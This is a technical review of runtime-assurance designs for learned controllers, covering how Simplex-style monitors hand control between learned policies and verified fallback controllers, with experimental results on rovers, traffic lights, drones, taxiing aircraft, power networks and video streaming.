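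The design has two nested regions. The drone must never leave the outer one, φ_safe, and the fallback controller may give control back only in the inner one, φ_safer. Engineers must show that the fallback controller keeps the drone inside φ_safe and brings it into φ_safer.

The decision module checks the drone once every Δ seconds. A state is in φ_safer only if no controller could take the drone out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds. One period covers the wait until the next check, and the other gives the fallback controller enough time to take over. The learned policy can therefore keep control for at least one period each time it regains it. Its first action needs no separate test because φ_safer already accounts for the worst possible action.

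Phan and colleagues point out that SOTER's test is more conservative than their look-ahead, since it ignores what the policy would do. It also depends less on assumptions, because it needs only the physical limits of the plant rather than a correct prediction of one policy's behaviour. For the rover, with one check per time step, two steps at top speed would add 0.16 m to the 0.41 m threshold, giving 0.57 m. Phan and colleagues use a larger value, 0.81 m, because they chose to allow for five steps to reduce switching.

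*SOTER on ROS* (2020), a follow-up that connects the framework to a widely used robot operating system, presents SOTER as the earlier of the two return mechanisms. Both designs leave room for a confidence estimate, though neither uses one to make decisions. A drone in φ_safer may return to the learned policy, and advice can make it wait there without changing the proof.

### Dwell time

The simplest way to delay a return is to wait. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems, where two controllers that are each stable can make a plant unstable if they alternate too quickly. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition on how long each controller must stay in charge. Suppose that under any one controller, a deviation from the target shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per time step, apart from an initial overshoot of at most a factor κ. After τ steps, the deviation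 is at most κρ^τ times its original size (plus the effect of disturbances). This factor is below 1 if

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

For example, with κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 13.2, so a dwell time of 14 steps suffices. Each period in charge then reduces the deviation by at least 8%. If control switches every 5 steps, the deviation could more than double in each period.

In the paper's algorithm, a learning component proposes which controller to use and a filter enforces the dwell time. The state stays bounded for any sequence of proposals, so the learning component is only advisory. But this result requires every controller in the pool to be stable. A learned policy has no proof of stability, and a bad one could destroy the plant if the filter kept it in control for 14 steps.

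With an unverified policy, the dwell time must therefore apply only to the fallback controller. A minimum stay for the policy would break the rule, because delaying the forward switch to the fallback extends the policy's control. A minimum stay for the fallback only delays the return to the policy, and that delay is always allowed. Jäger and colleagues apply the dwell time this way, and the check on the policy's action can end the policy's turn at any moment.

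The gap between the rover's two thresholds, which control engineers call hysteresis, has a similar effect to a timer. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a hysteresis band on the score that triggers switching guarantees a minimum dwell time, because the score needs time to cross the band. The rover's band is 0.81 − 0.41 = 0.4 m wide and its top speed is 0.8 m/s, so crossing takes at least 0.5 s. The guarantee is slightly shorter, at four steps, because the decision module tests one step ahead. Unlike a timer, this delay never forces the policy to stay in charge.

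However, a dwell time only slows oscillation. If the situation that caused the first switch lasts ten minutes and the dwell time is ten seconds, the controllers can swap dozens of times.

### Blended control

All these designs change the command abruptly when they switch. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute, which can make the patient dizzy. They replace the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' actions:

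u = w·u_policy + (1 − w)·u_fallback

Ordinary Simplex is the special case in which w is always 1 or 0. With intermediate weights, the policy regains influence gradually, so control does not return at a single moment. In this design, a separate reinforcement learning algorithm chooses w. In tests, a small remote-controlled car that used the design to combine a neural network with a conventional lane-detection program left the track 60% less often than under the network alone.

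Blending breaks the safety induction because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore limit their method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations. In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues say they chose Simplex partly because blended controllers are hard to certify. The weight w also breaks the rule about advice, since a high value gives the policy more influence with nothing to check it.

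Engineers can add the check back. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the actions in the interior of the safe region, but execute the fallback controller's action alone at the boundary. Let D be the safety margin, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the region and 0 at the boundary. The fallback controller's share of the action is

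λ = (e^(p(1−D)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The fallback controller's share λ is 0 at D = 1 and 1 at D = 0 for any positive p. The learning algorithm adjusts p, which determines how early the share grows. Halfway to the boundary, the share is 38% if p = 1 but only 8% if p = 5. The policy's random exploration is multiplied by 1 − λ, so the system explores less as it approaches the boundary.

Cao and colleagues compared this design with hard switching and with a blend that had no enforcement at the boundary. On a simulated quadrotor, their design had no safety violations in five training runs, while the unenforced blend averaged about 47,000, with enormous variation between runs. On a simulated insulin task, the unenforced blend also had no violations, so a lack of violations on an easy task is weak evidence that a blend is safe.

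Hard switching averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor, although in theory it should have had none. The monitor in these experiments tested only the current state, not the proposed action, so its margin had to be large enough to cover any action the policy might take in one step, and it probably wasn't always. Cao and colleagues found that smaller margins led to more violations. Blending relies less on this margin because it moves the plant away from the boundary earlier. This is a practical advantage, but it does not prove that blending prevents violations.

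### A wrapper in which the policy's value estimate decides

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that lets advice authorise giving control back to the learned policy, and still proves a theorem about it. The design is for tasks in which the plant must reach a goal region and stay there, such as swinging up a pendulum. The fallback controller does this with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, but not efficiently. The learned policy is more efficient but has no guarantee.

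Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. It estimates the return that the policy will earn from the present state. The wrapper uses this estimate to choose a controller at each step:

1. It keeps a record of a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state.
2. If the present estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the policy acts and the present estimate becomes the new reference.
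3. Otherwise, the policy still acts with a small probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback controller acts in the remaining cases.

The proof shows that the policy acts only a finite number of times. Each improvement raises the reference by at least ν, and the critic's output has an upper bound, so the number of improvements is finite. For example, if the first estimate is −200, the bound is 0 and ν = 1, there can be at most 200 improvements. The number of random turns is also finite, because their probabilities have a finite sum. If the probability starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 1% per step, the expected number of random turns is at most 0.5/0.01 = 50. After the policy's last turn, only the fallback controller acts, and it reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from any state in which the policy may have left the plant.

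This argument holds even if the critic's estimates are badly wrong, because it requires only an upper bound on them. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, impose this bound by clipping the critic's output. For example, in a task where no reward is positive, they replace any estimate above 0 with 0.

The theorem assumes that the fallback controller can reach the goal from every state, so nothing the policy does can stop the controller from reaching it eventually. This is why advice can authorise a return here, despite the rule that it must not. The assumption fits a pendulum, which can swing up again after it falls over, but the theorem does not cover a rover that may be beyond repair after hitting a wall. Malaniya and colleagues state that their wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of constraints on the state.

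This guarantee also applies only to the long run. If the probability of random turns starts near 1 and shrinks very slowly, the wrapper behaves almost exactly like the unprotected policy throughout a short task, and the theorem still holds. Both papers also prove bounds on how far the plant can stray from the goal and how long it takes to settle there. These bounds require stronger assumptions, including a guaranteed rate at which the fallback controller approaches the goal.

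### Repeated returns

The rule that wrong advice harms only performance assumes perfect enforcement. If sensors, models or timing can fail, each return to the learned policy is another chance for the enforcing monitor to fail.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that enforcement fails on 0.1% of returns and that these failures are independent of each other. If the controllers oscillate and the policy regains control once a minute, an eight-hour shift contains 480 returns. The chance of at least one failure is

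1 − 0.999^480 ≈ 0.38

or about 38%. With 10 returns in the same shift, it is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. In both cases, the monitor is equally reliable and the advice can only restrict. Falsely high confidence has raised the risk simply by allowing more returns. An estimate that flickers between high and low could do the same.

Assuming that returns fail independently is a strong assumption. If failures instead came from a sensor that is faulty for one whole shift in a thousand and perfect otherwise, the chance of a failure during a shift would be 0.1%, whether there were 10 returns or 480. In a real system, some causes persist for a whole shift and others vary from one return to the next, so the true chance could lie anywhere between this figure and the one calculated under independence.

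A limit on the number of returns addresses this risk without relying on the confidence estimate. For instance, the decision module could leave the fallback controller in charge after the tenth return until a person has investigated the cause. Under the assumptions above, this would keep the chance of a failure to about 1% per shift, however wrong the advice was.

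## Experiments that add advice or return switching to an enforcing monitor

The proofs show that advice does not endanger safety as long as it can only restrict the learned policy. They do not show whether advice improves performance, which depends on how good the advice is and on what goes wrong. The most direct test is to run a system with only an enforcing monitor, then again with advice added. Wheatman and colleagues published such a comparison in 2021, using simulated traffic lights.

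### Traffic lights with two monitors

RADICS divides the plant's states into four regions: safe, questionable, danger and failed. The learned policy controls the plant in the safe region, and the fallback controller controls it in the danger region. Engineers make the danger region wide enough for the fallback to reverse a decline before the plant reaches the failed region, where it has broken one of its requirements. The advisory monitor has an effect only in the questionable region, which lies between the safe and danger regions.

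The case study was a two-by-two grid of intersections with eight roads leading in, simulated in steps of 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller ran the lights on a fixed cycle. Wheatman and colleagues trained the learned policy for 80 million steps, which took about a week, with 500 vehicles per hour entering on each road. Under those conditions it performed about 10% better than the fallback.

The enforcing monitor measured the average speed of all the cars. The advisory monitor ran a test simulation every 10 seconds. It took the inflow of cars over the previous 10 seconds, simulated the next 100 seconds, and passed the predicted average speed to the decision module, which applied two rules:

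- Forward switch: the measured speed or the predicted speed is below 4 m/s.
- Return switch: the measured speed and the predicted speed are both above 5 m/s, and at least 60 seconds have passed since the forward switch.

The "or" in the forward rule and the "and" in the return rule mean that this advice can only restrict the policy.

The test run lasted 25,000 steps, or about 42 minutes. Traffic was the same as in training for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 3,000 steps (five minutes), the inflow on seven of the eight roads dropped to 100 vehicles per hour, which reduced the total from 4,000 to 1,200. Normal traffic then resumed for the last 12,000 steps. The average speeds, in m/s, were:

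| Controller | Before the anomaly | During the anomaly | After the anomaly | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Learned policy alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Both controllers, enforcing monitor only | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Both controllers, both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

During the anomaly, the policy alone was 2.48 m/s slower than the fallback. The enforcing monitor recovered half of this difference, and with the forecast added, it recovered about two-thirds. Over the whole run, the forecast raised the average speed by 0.18 m/s. Weighted by the length of each period, about 0.05 m/s of this gain came from the anomaly and about 0.13 m/s from the 20 minutes afterwards. The policy took a long time to recover from bad traffic, so it probably benefited from taking over a grid in better condition.

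### How the forecast stopped the oscillation

With the enforcing monitor alone, the system oscillated during the anomaly. A 60-second wait cannot prevent this by itself, because a five-minute anomaly is long enough for several cycles.

With the forecast, the switch to the fallback came much earlier, because the test simulation reflected the unusual inflow before the measured speed had fallen to 4 m/s. After the fallback had restored the speed, the test simulations kept predicting trouble for as long as the inflow stayed unusual, so control did not return to the policy. These predictions must have been about the policy, since the fallback handled the same traffic at 5.90 m/s. The forecast therefore estimated how the policy would perform if it regained control, information the enforcing monitor had lacked.

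This is only indirect evidence for confidence estimates. The advisory signal came from a forward simulation, much like the look-ahead return condition of Phan and colleagues, and not from the network's own confidence. The traffic rule also had fixed thresholds, whereas the general design lets a more confident policy go further into the questionable region. Wheatman and colleagues planned to build monitors that measure how similar a situation is to the training data, or how close the network is to choosing a different action.

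The forecast also had an advantage that real systems lack, because the traffic it predicted was itself simulated. Its weak point was the inflow estimate. On a road with 100 vehicles per hour, a car arrives every 36 seconds on average, so 10 seconds of data will often contain none.

Wheatman and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. It was a single run on a small grid, with a policy they considered insufficiently trained and an anomaly they chose because the policy handled it badly. They also did not compare the forecast with a longer wait. A five-minute wait would have stopped the oscillation in this run too, although after a shorter disturbance it would have delayed the return to the policy unnecessarily.

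The design also requires that no single decision can cause a failure. The enforcing monitor in the traffic study checks the average speed, not individual actions, so it can only catch a gradual decline. If one action could be fatal, the fallback would have to stay in control permanently. Wheatman and colleagues think this requirement probably rules out using the design in self-driving cars.

### Retraining the policy while the fallback is in charge

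A forecast can keep the policy out of a situation it handles badly, but it doesn't improve the policy. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, Phan and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the forward switch by retraining the policy before returning control to it. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it assumes nothing about the policy.

While the fallback controller operates the plant, the policy keeps proposing actions that the plant does not execute. At each time step, a simulation computes what the proposed action would have done, and the learning algorithm uses the result to update the policy. For the rover, the reward was −20,000 for an unrecoverable action and 10,000 for reaching the target. Any other action received a small penalty that grew with the distance to the target.

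Phan and colleagues ran this system from 10,000 random starting positions in a field of 12 obstacles. Forward switches occurred in 456 runs, and the fallback was in control for 70,974 time steps, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested several versions of the policy without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions. A test run ended when the policy proposed an unrecoverable action, reached the target, or used up 500 time steps.

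| Version of the policy | Unrecoverable action | Out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more samples of initial training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more samples of initial training | 108 | 78 | 814 |
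| 3 million more samples of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining reduced the number of runs with a forward switch from 100 to 8 per 1,000 runs, and the policy also reached the target more often. Extending the initial training by 3 million samples helped much less. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the samples come from. Initial training starts from random positions, while retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the policy makes its mistakes.

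The comparison slightly favors retraining because the system also stored samples while the policy was in charge. Over 10,000 runs it probably collected more than a million samples, although it made only 71,000 updates. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training, retraining and testing, so the result shows that a policy can learn from its mistakes in a familiar environment but is not evidence about unfamiliar ones. After retraining, there were still 8 failures in 1,000 runs, so the rover still needs its enforcing monitor.

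Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training of the artificial pancreas (the insulin pump controller) early, to imitate a policy trained on the wrong patient data. Forward switches occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the policies alone, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. They report 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 forward switches if every step under the fallback brings an update. An undertrained policy for balancing a pendulum improved similarly, from 976 unrecoverable runs in 1,000 to none.

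All these experiments measured the effect of retraining. None compared different return rules, or compared returning control with never returning it. But they show that what happens while the fallback controller is running can matter as much as when control is returned.

### Why corrected actions taught the policies so little

In the pendulum experiment described earlier, the choice of training data determined whether the policies passed. Those trained only on corrected actions failed all 1,000 tests, on average after about 15 of the 500 time steps, while those trained with penalties passed every test.

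The likely reason is that correction keeps the mistake out of the data the algorithm learns from. Suppose the policy proposes a voltage that would make the pendulum fall. The fallback controller replaces it with a safe voltage, and the algorithm records the state, the safe voltage and a good result. Nothing in this record lowers the estimated value of the proposed voltage. With penalties, the algorithm records the proposed voltage with a bad reward, while the fallback brings the run to a safe end.

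Phan and colleagues also tried replacing unrecoverable actions with random recoverable ones, in case this particular fallback was the problem. The policies again failed in every test run.

For return switching, this means that time under the fallback controller does not by itself make the policy safer. If the policy's training data contain only the fallback's corrections, the policy may resume control and repeat the action that caused the first switch. Phan and colleagues also rejected training the policy to imitate the fallback, because it might then lose the performance that justified using a learned policy.

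### A return rule without a timer

Later work has also looked for ways to avoid waiting longer than necessary. In their 2026 design for the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues replace the fixed dwell time with a condition on the robot's state. They combine its distance from the path and its heading error into a single number V, which is 0 when the robot is exactly on course. Within a certain inner region, where V ≤ c, they prove that the fallback controller keeps reducing V. Control returns to the policy when

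V ≤ α·c

for some α between 0 and 1. A small α makes the robot recover more fully before the policy returns, which reduces switching at the edge of the region.

The robot may also change fallback controllers during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter guaranteed recovery time. With two fallback controllers, this rule allows at most one change per recovery, so the robot cannot alternate between them.

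Jäger and colleagues argue that a dwell time is unnecessary because V keeps shrinking in the inner region however the controllers alternate. This holds only if every controller reduces V, and there is no proof that the learned policy does. Their algorithm, as printed, also executes the policy's first action after a return without testing it. At the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, it moves at most 7.5 cm in one control period of 0.05 seconds, so a large enough gap between the inner region and the edge of the recoverable region would keep the robot recoverable during that action. Whether the return is safe therefore depends on α and the shape of the two regions.

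The condition also depends only on the robot's position and heading, so a policy that is still faulty regains control once the robot is back on course.

### Using a proof-based monitor as advice

Return rules solve only part of the problem, because an enforcing monitor can also trigger too many forward switches. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with two monitors for different time scales. The learned controller was a neural network that steered a simulated racing car along a series of waypoints. It was trained by imitating a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning, but the monitors do not depend on how it was trained.

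The long-term monitor came from a theorem prover. If its conditions hold at every step, the car can reach the next waypoint within the required range of speeds. The short-term monitor computed all the positions that the car could reach within a limited time, and checked whether any of them overlapped with an obstacle or the edge of the track. Together they define three zones:

- Green: both monitors accept the network's action, and the network stays in control.
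- Yellow: only the long-term monitor objects. The network stays in control, but the system prepares a target state for a possible recovery.
- Red: the short-term monitor objects, and the fallback controller steers towards the prepared target.

The long-term monitor is therefore advisory, even though its conditions rest on a formal proof, and the short-term monitor is enforcing. Control returns to the network as soon as the short-term monitor accepts the network's action again.

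Lin and colleagues chose this arrangement because the long-term monitor raised many false alarms. On an L-shaped track, the network drove well and the short-term monitor raised no alarms, but the long-term monitor raised them repeatedly. Some came just after the car had passed a waypoint, before it received the next one. Others came while the network was gently correcting a large deviation. The model used in the proof left out wheel slip and counter-steering, so some normal driving counted as a violation. If the long-term monitor had been enforcing, the fallback would have frequently interrupted the network for small deviations.

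On two other tracks, the network drove the car off the road at bends that were not in its training data. With the monitors and the fallback controller, the car stayed on the track. In a test with three moving obstacles, the fallback took over while the car was passing the first one, and there was no collision. Lin and colleagues present these results mainly as plots of the car's path, without counts over many runs.

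The short-term monitor interrupts less often but gives a weaker guarantee. It checks that the car will not hit anything within its time limit, but not that the fallback could still recover afterwards, which the safety induction requires. A car could pass the check and still be going too fast for a bend it would reach just after the time limit. The recovery also relies on finding a suitable target state by sampling, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

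### Learning when to switch

Engineers design all these switching rules by hand, and Nesti and colleagues note that they have to design a new one for each system. Ramakrishna and colleagues considered balancing safety against performance in the decision logic one of the main difficulties with Simplex. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) returned to this problem in *Dynamic Simplex*. Reinforcement learning can search for this balance automatically by treating the choice of controller as the action.

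*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied this idea to a simulated six-rotor drone that must stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. At each step, the learned rule either lets the autopilot continue or deploys the parachute. The penalty is 1 for leaving the box, α for deploying the parachute, and 0 for flying safely. The value of α roughly sets how likely the drone must be to leave the box before deployment is worthwhile.

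The simulator has more than 250 state variables, but the rule uses only the distances to the edges of the box, the drone's velocity, the wind and whether the parachute is open. It estimates the value of each choice as a weighted sum of these quantities. Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks for the switching rule because it must be easy to verify. They argued that predicting whether a drone is about to leave its airspace is much easier than flying it along a route, so a simple model should be enough.

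Training was difficult because the parachute cannot be undone. Learning algorithms usually explore by sometimes choosing at random. If a random deployment had a probability of only 0.5% per step, the chance of one during a flight of 1,000 steps would be

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.99

so the algorithm would hardly ever experience a completed mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first training on flights controlled by a simple hand-written rule, which deploys the parachute when the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge.

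Without a monitor, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights in random winds. Across the settings Lazarus and colleagues tried, the learned rule gave a better trade-off between deployments and departures than the hand-written one. This is plausible, since a drone flying parallel to the edge is in less danger than one flying towards it at the same distance. However, the autopilot never regains control, so the experiment provides no evidence about return switching, which they left for future work.

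### Learning both switches

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a rule that selects a controller at every step, so it covers both the forward and the return switch. In their main experiments, the rule earned a reward of 1 for each step in which the untrusted controller was in charge, and a large penalty for a safety violation. They prove that a penalty of

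r_max / (γ^n·(1 − γ))

is large enough, where r_max is the highest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. The total reward can never exceed r_max/(1 − γ), and the penalty outweighs this amount even after n steps of discounting. Any unsafe run therefore has a negative total, while a safe run cannot. If a safe rule exists, the rule with the highest total reward must be safe.

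The experiments use the maximum run length in place of n. For car following, with r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and runs of 150 steps, the total reward cannot exceed 200, and the penalty is 200/0.995^150, or about 424.

The theorem applies only to the best possible rule, which training may not find, so the safety of the final rule depends on testing. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks, tested them after each round, and kept the best performer among those that had no violations.

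In each task, one or more vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it. Miller and colleagues compared the learned rule with a conventional one that computes the states reachable under the untrusted controller and switches if any of them is unsafe. In 100 runs per task with random conditions, neither rule led to a violation. The untrusted controller was in charge for the following shares of the time:

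| Task | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle moving in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule was less restrictive in three tasks and more restrictive in two, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that training had found a safe rule but not the best one. It was also much faster, taking about 6 ms per decision with four followers, compared with 876 ms for the reachability rule.

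How often the untrusted controller runs is an imperfect measure of performance, though. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the follower for staying close to its assigned position, the learned rule for car following used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time. The untrusted controllers here were conventional and hand-written, and the safer controller was apparently better at keeping position.

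Seeing no violations in 100 runs is also weak evidence of safety. If each run had a 3% chance of a violation, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 runs.

### What a learned rule gives up

Miller and colleagues use two small examples to explain why conventional rules can fail. In one, a monitor switches to the fallback only when it predicts a collision, which may be too late for the fallback to prevent it. Looking further ahead does not always help. The short-term monitor of Lin and colleagues has this weakness.

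The measurements do not demonstrate the flaw as clearly. In tests with fixed starting conditions, the conventional rules led to violations in three cases, all in car following. But this was the only task where those rules tested for the recoverable region. That test should have kept the vehicle safe if it started inside the region, so perhaps some runs started outside it.

In the other example, the rule does use the recoverable region. Suppose the fallback would crash from a certain state, but the untrusted controller would steer back to safety. A recoverable-region monitor never lets the plant enter this state. The optimal rule may let it enter and leave the untrusted controller in charge, because in the model this is safe and earns more reward.

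This extra freedom makes safety depend on the untrusted controller again. The rule is safe only as long as that controller behaves as it did when the rule was trained. If engineers retrain the controller, or if it behaves differently in some situation, the plant may reach a state from which the fallback cannot keep it safe.

Engineers could avoid this dependence by using the learned rule only as advice, alongside an enforcing monitor that tests every action against the recoverable region. They would give up some of the performance gain, because the plant could no longer enter states from which only the policy can recover.

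## Experiments in which a confidence estimate alone decides

Using a learned signal only as advice requires a separate check that the plant can still recover, and some systems have no such check. To build one, engineers need to know the region of states from which the plant can recover, and they need a reliable reading of its current state. For a robot arm that pushes a plug into a socket, they may have no model accurate enough to compute the region. A drone that finds obstacles with a camera gets part of its state from a neural network, so a check on distance is only as reliable as the network's output. In other applications, such as choosing the picture quality of a video stream, the danger is poor performance, and no states are clearly unsafe.

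Designers in these situations often let a confidence estimate decide which controller acts. The estimate then works as an enforcing monitor, and a falsely high value can leave the learned policy in control with no other safeguard. Most of the evidence for these designs comes from experiments, although one design also has a statistical guarantee.

### Planning for a failure of perception

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from camera images. The controller uses conventional model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, executes the first command and then plans again. The learned component is the perception network rather than a policy, but the switching problem is much the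 same.

The network's 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into a run, the network's estimates worsened immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

The fallback controller uses only measurements that stay reliable when perception fails. The aircraft can still measure its speed, which is enough to brake to a stop, and once stopped it is safe without a camera. Sinha and colleagues call a set of such safe states a recovery set. A drone that has landed in an empty field is also in a recovery set.

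At every step, the planner computes two plans:

- A normal plan carries out the task using the network's estimates.
- A fallback plan brings the plant into the recovery set using only the reliable measurements. It must work for any disturbance within known limits and any perception error within a chosen tolerance, which for the aircraft was 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading.

Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the plant has already executed the first command of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex serves the same purpose.

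Keeping a fallback plan available can change how the plant behaves in normal operation. In another simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The planner slowed the drone and kept a plan for landing on the near side until it found one that reached the far side. A simpler version of the planner looked for a fallback plan only after perception had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road.

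Sinha and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe if the alarm comes by the first step at which the perception error exceeds the tolerance. A larger tolerance triggers the fallback less often but makes normal operation more cautious.

### Setting the threshold from a chosen miss rate

The alarm depends on an anomaly score, which is the error a second network makes when it compresses and reconstructs an image. This network learns from the training images, and its error tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones. To set the score that triggers the fallback, Sinha and colleagues adapted conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to bound an error rate. They recorded runs in which a supervisor knew the aircraft's true position, and noted the anomaly score at the first step of each perception failure. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score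 is lower than nearly all of these scores.

Let δ be the share of recorded failures that the threshold may miss, and n the number of recorded failures. Then

P(missed alarm | perception fails) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + d

where d is the statistical distance between the failures met in calibration and those met in use. With δ = 0.05 and n = 49, the bound is 7% plus d.

The term d is zero if the planner and the distribution of environments are the same in calibration and in use. The conditions may be new to the perception network, as rain and snow were here, but the calibration runs must sample them as often as they will occur in use. If the conditions change again after calibration, d can be large, and Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The guarantee therefore covers only shifts that engineers have anticipated and sampled.

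The bound holds even if the anomaly score is poor, because a poor score leads to more false alarms, not more missed failures. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, engineers need more than 19 recorded failures. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm every time.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The measured miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms at risk tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left the runway.

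*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) also starts from a chosen miss rate, but for a reinforcement learning policy that runs a simulated local electricity network by setting generators, batteries and transformers. The fallback controller solves an optimisation problem at each step to find a cheap action within the network's limits.

The confidence estimate comes from several critics, each of which predicts a probability distribution for the return instead of a single number. Zhang uses their predictions to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove, such as passing clouds over solar panels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance about a situation that was missing from training. If the critics produce B predictions P₁ to P_B with average P*, then

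aleatoric uncertainty = the average variance within the predictions

epistemic uncertainty = (1/B) · Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

where W₂ is a distance between distributions. Suppose that one critic predicts a return of exactly −10 and another predicts exactly −20. Their average is −15, and each lies at a distance of 5 from it, so the epistemic uncertainty is 25 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If both critics instead predict an even chance of −10 or −20, they agree completely. The epistemic uncertainty is now 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 25. Only epistemic uncertainty triggers the fallback.

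To set the threshold, Zhang collects calibration states in which the policy did much worse than a reference policy, and calculates the epistemic uncertainty in each. The threshold is the value that a chosen fraction of these states falls below. This fraction is the accepted miss rate:

| Accepted miss rate | Test episodes in which the fallback acted | Excess constraint cost removed in critical states |
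|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost penalises voltages outside their limits and overloaded equipment. The fallback was thus effective, but it had to act in most episodes.

The accepted miss rate applies only to the calibration states, which Zhang generated by artificially changing demand, solar output and prices. Zhang's method has no equivalent of the bound for fallback-safe MPC, so a different kind of disturbance could cause more misses than the operator accepted.

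### Novelty and disagreement as signals

A well-chosen threshold cannot compensate for a signal that barely responds to the relevant problem. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of three signals. Their learned policy, Pensieve, chooses the quality of each four-second piece of a video. It earns reward for high quality and loses reward for pauses and for sudden changes in quality. The fallback is a simple, widely tested rule called Buffer-Based. The signals were:

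- Novelty of states. A classifier learns what network speeds were typical in training and flags recent speeds that fall outside this range.
- Disagreement among five policies. Their training differs only in the random initial weights of the networks, and the signal measures how far their action probabilities lie from the average.
- Disagreement among five value functions. Each one estimates the future return of the same policy.

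For both kinds of disagreement, Rotman and colleagues discard the two outputs farthest from the average and use the other three. To avoid switching to the fallback controller because of a single odd reading, they require the novelty classifier to flag three steps in a row. A disagreement signal must vary by more than a threshold over the last five steps, and must do so several times in succession.

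To compare the three monitors fairly, Rotman and colleagues also set the two disagreement thresholds so that all of them led to the same performance under training conditions. Otherwise, a very cautious monitor would look good under distribution shift whatever signal it used.

The experiments used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. When training and test data came from the same set, adding a monitor to Pensieve lowered its performance, but it still did better than Buffer-Based. In the 30 combinations with different training and test sets, Pensieve alone usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random.

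All three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results across these 30 combinations, but by very different amounts. Novelty detection had the highest average and the highest worst-case result. Disagreement among value functions had the highest single result, probably because it let Pensieve continue in some unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. Disagreement among policies had a slightly better median than the other two, but its worst result was far lower and its average was below that of random choice.

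Rotman and colleagues suggest that the policies disagreed too much even under familiar conditions, because different policies can all be good while choosing different actions. To match the other monitors' performance under those conditions, the monitor needed a threshold that allowed a lot of disagreement, and it then missed the disagreement caused by unfamiliar conditions. The value functions did not have this problem because they all evaluated the same policy.

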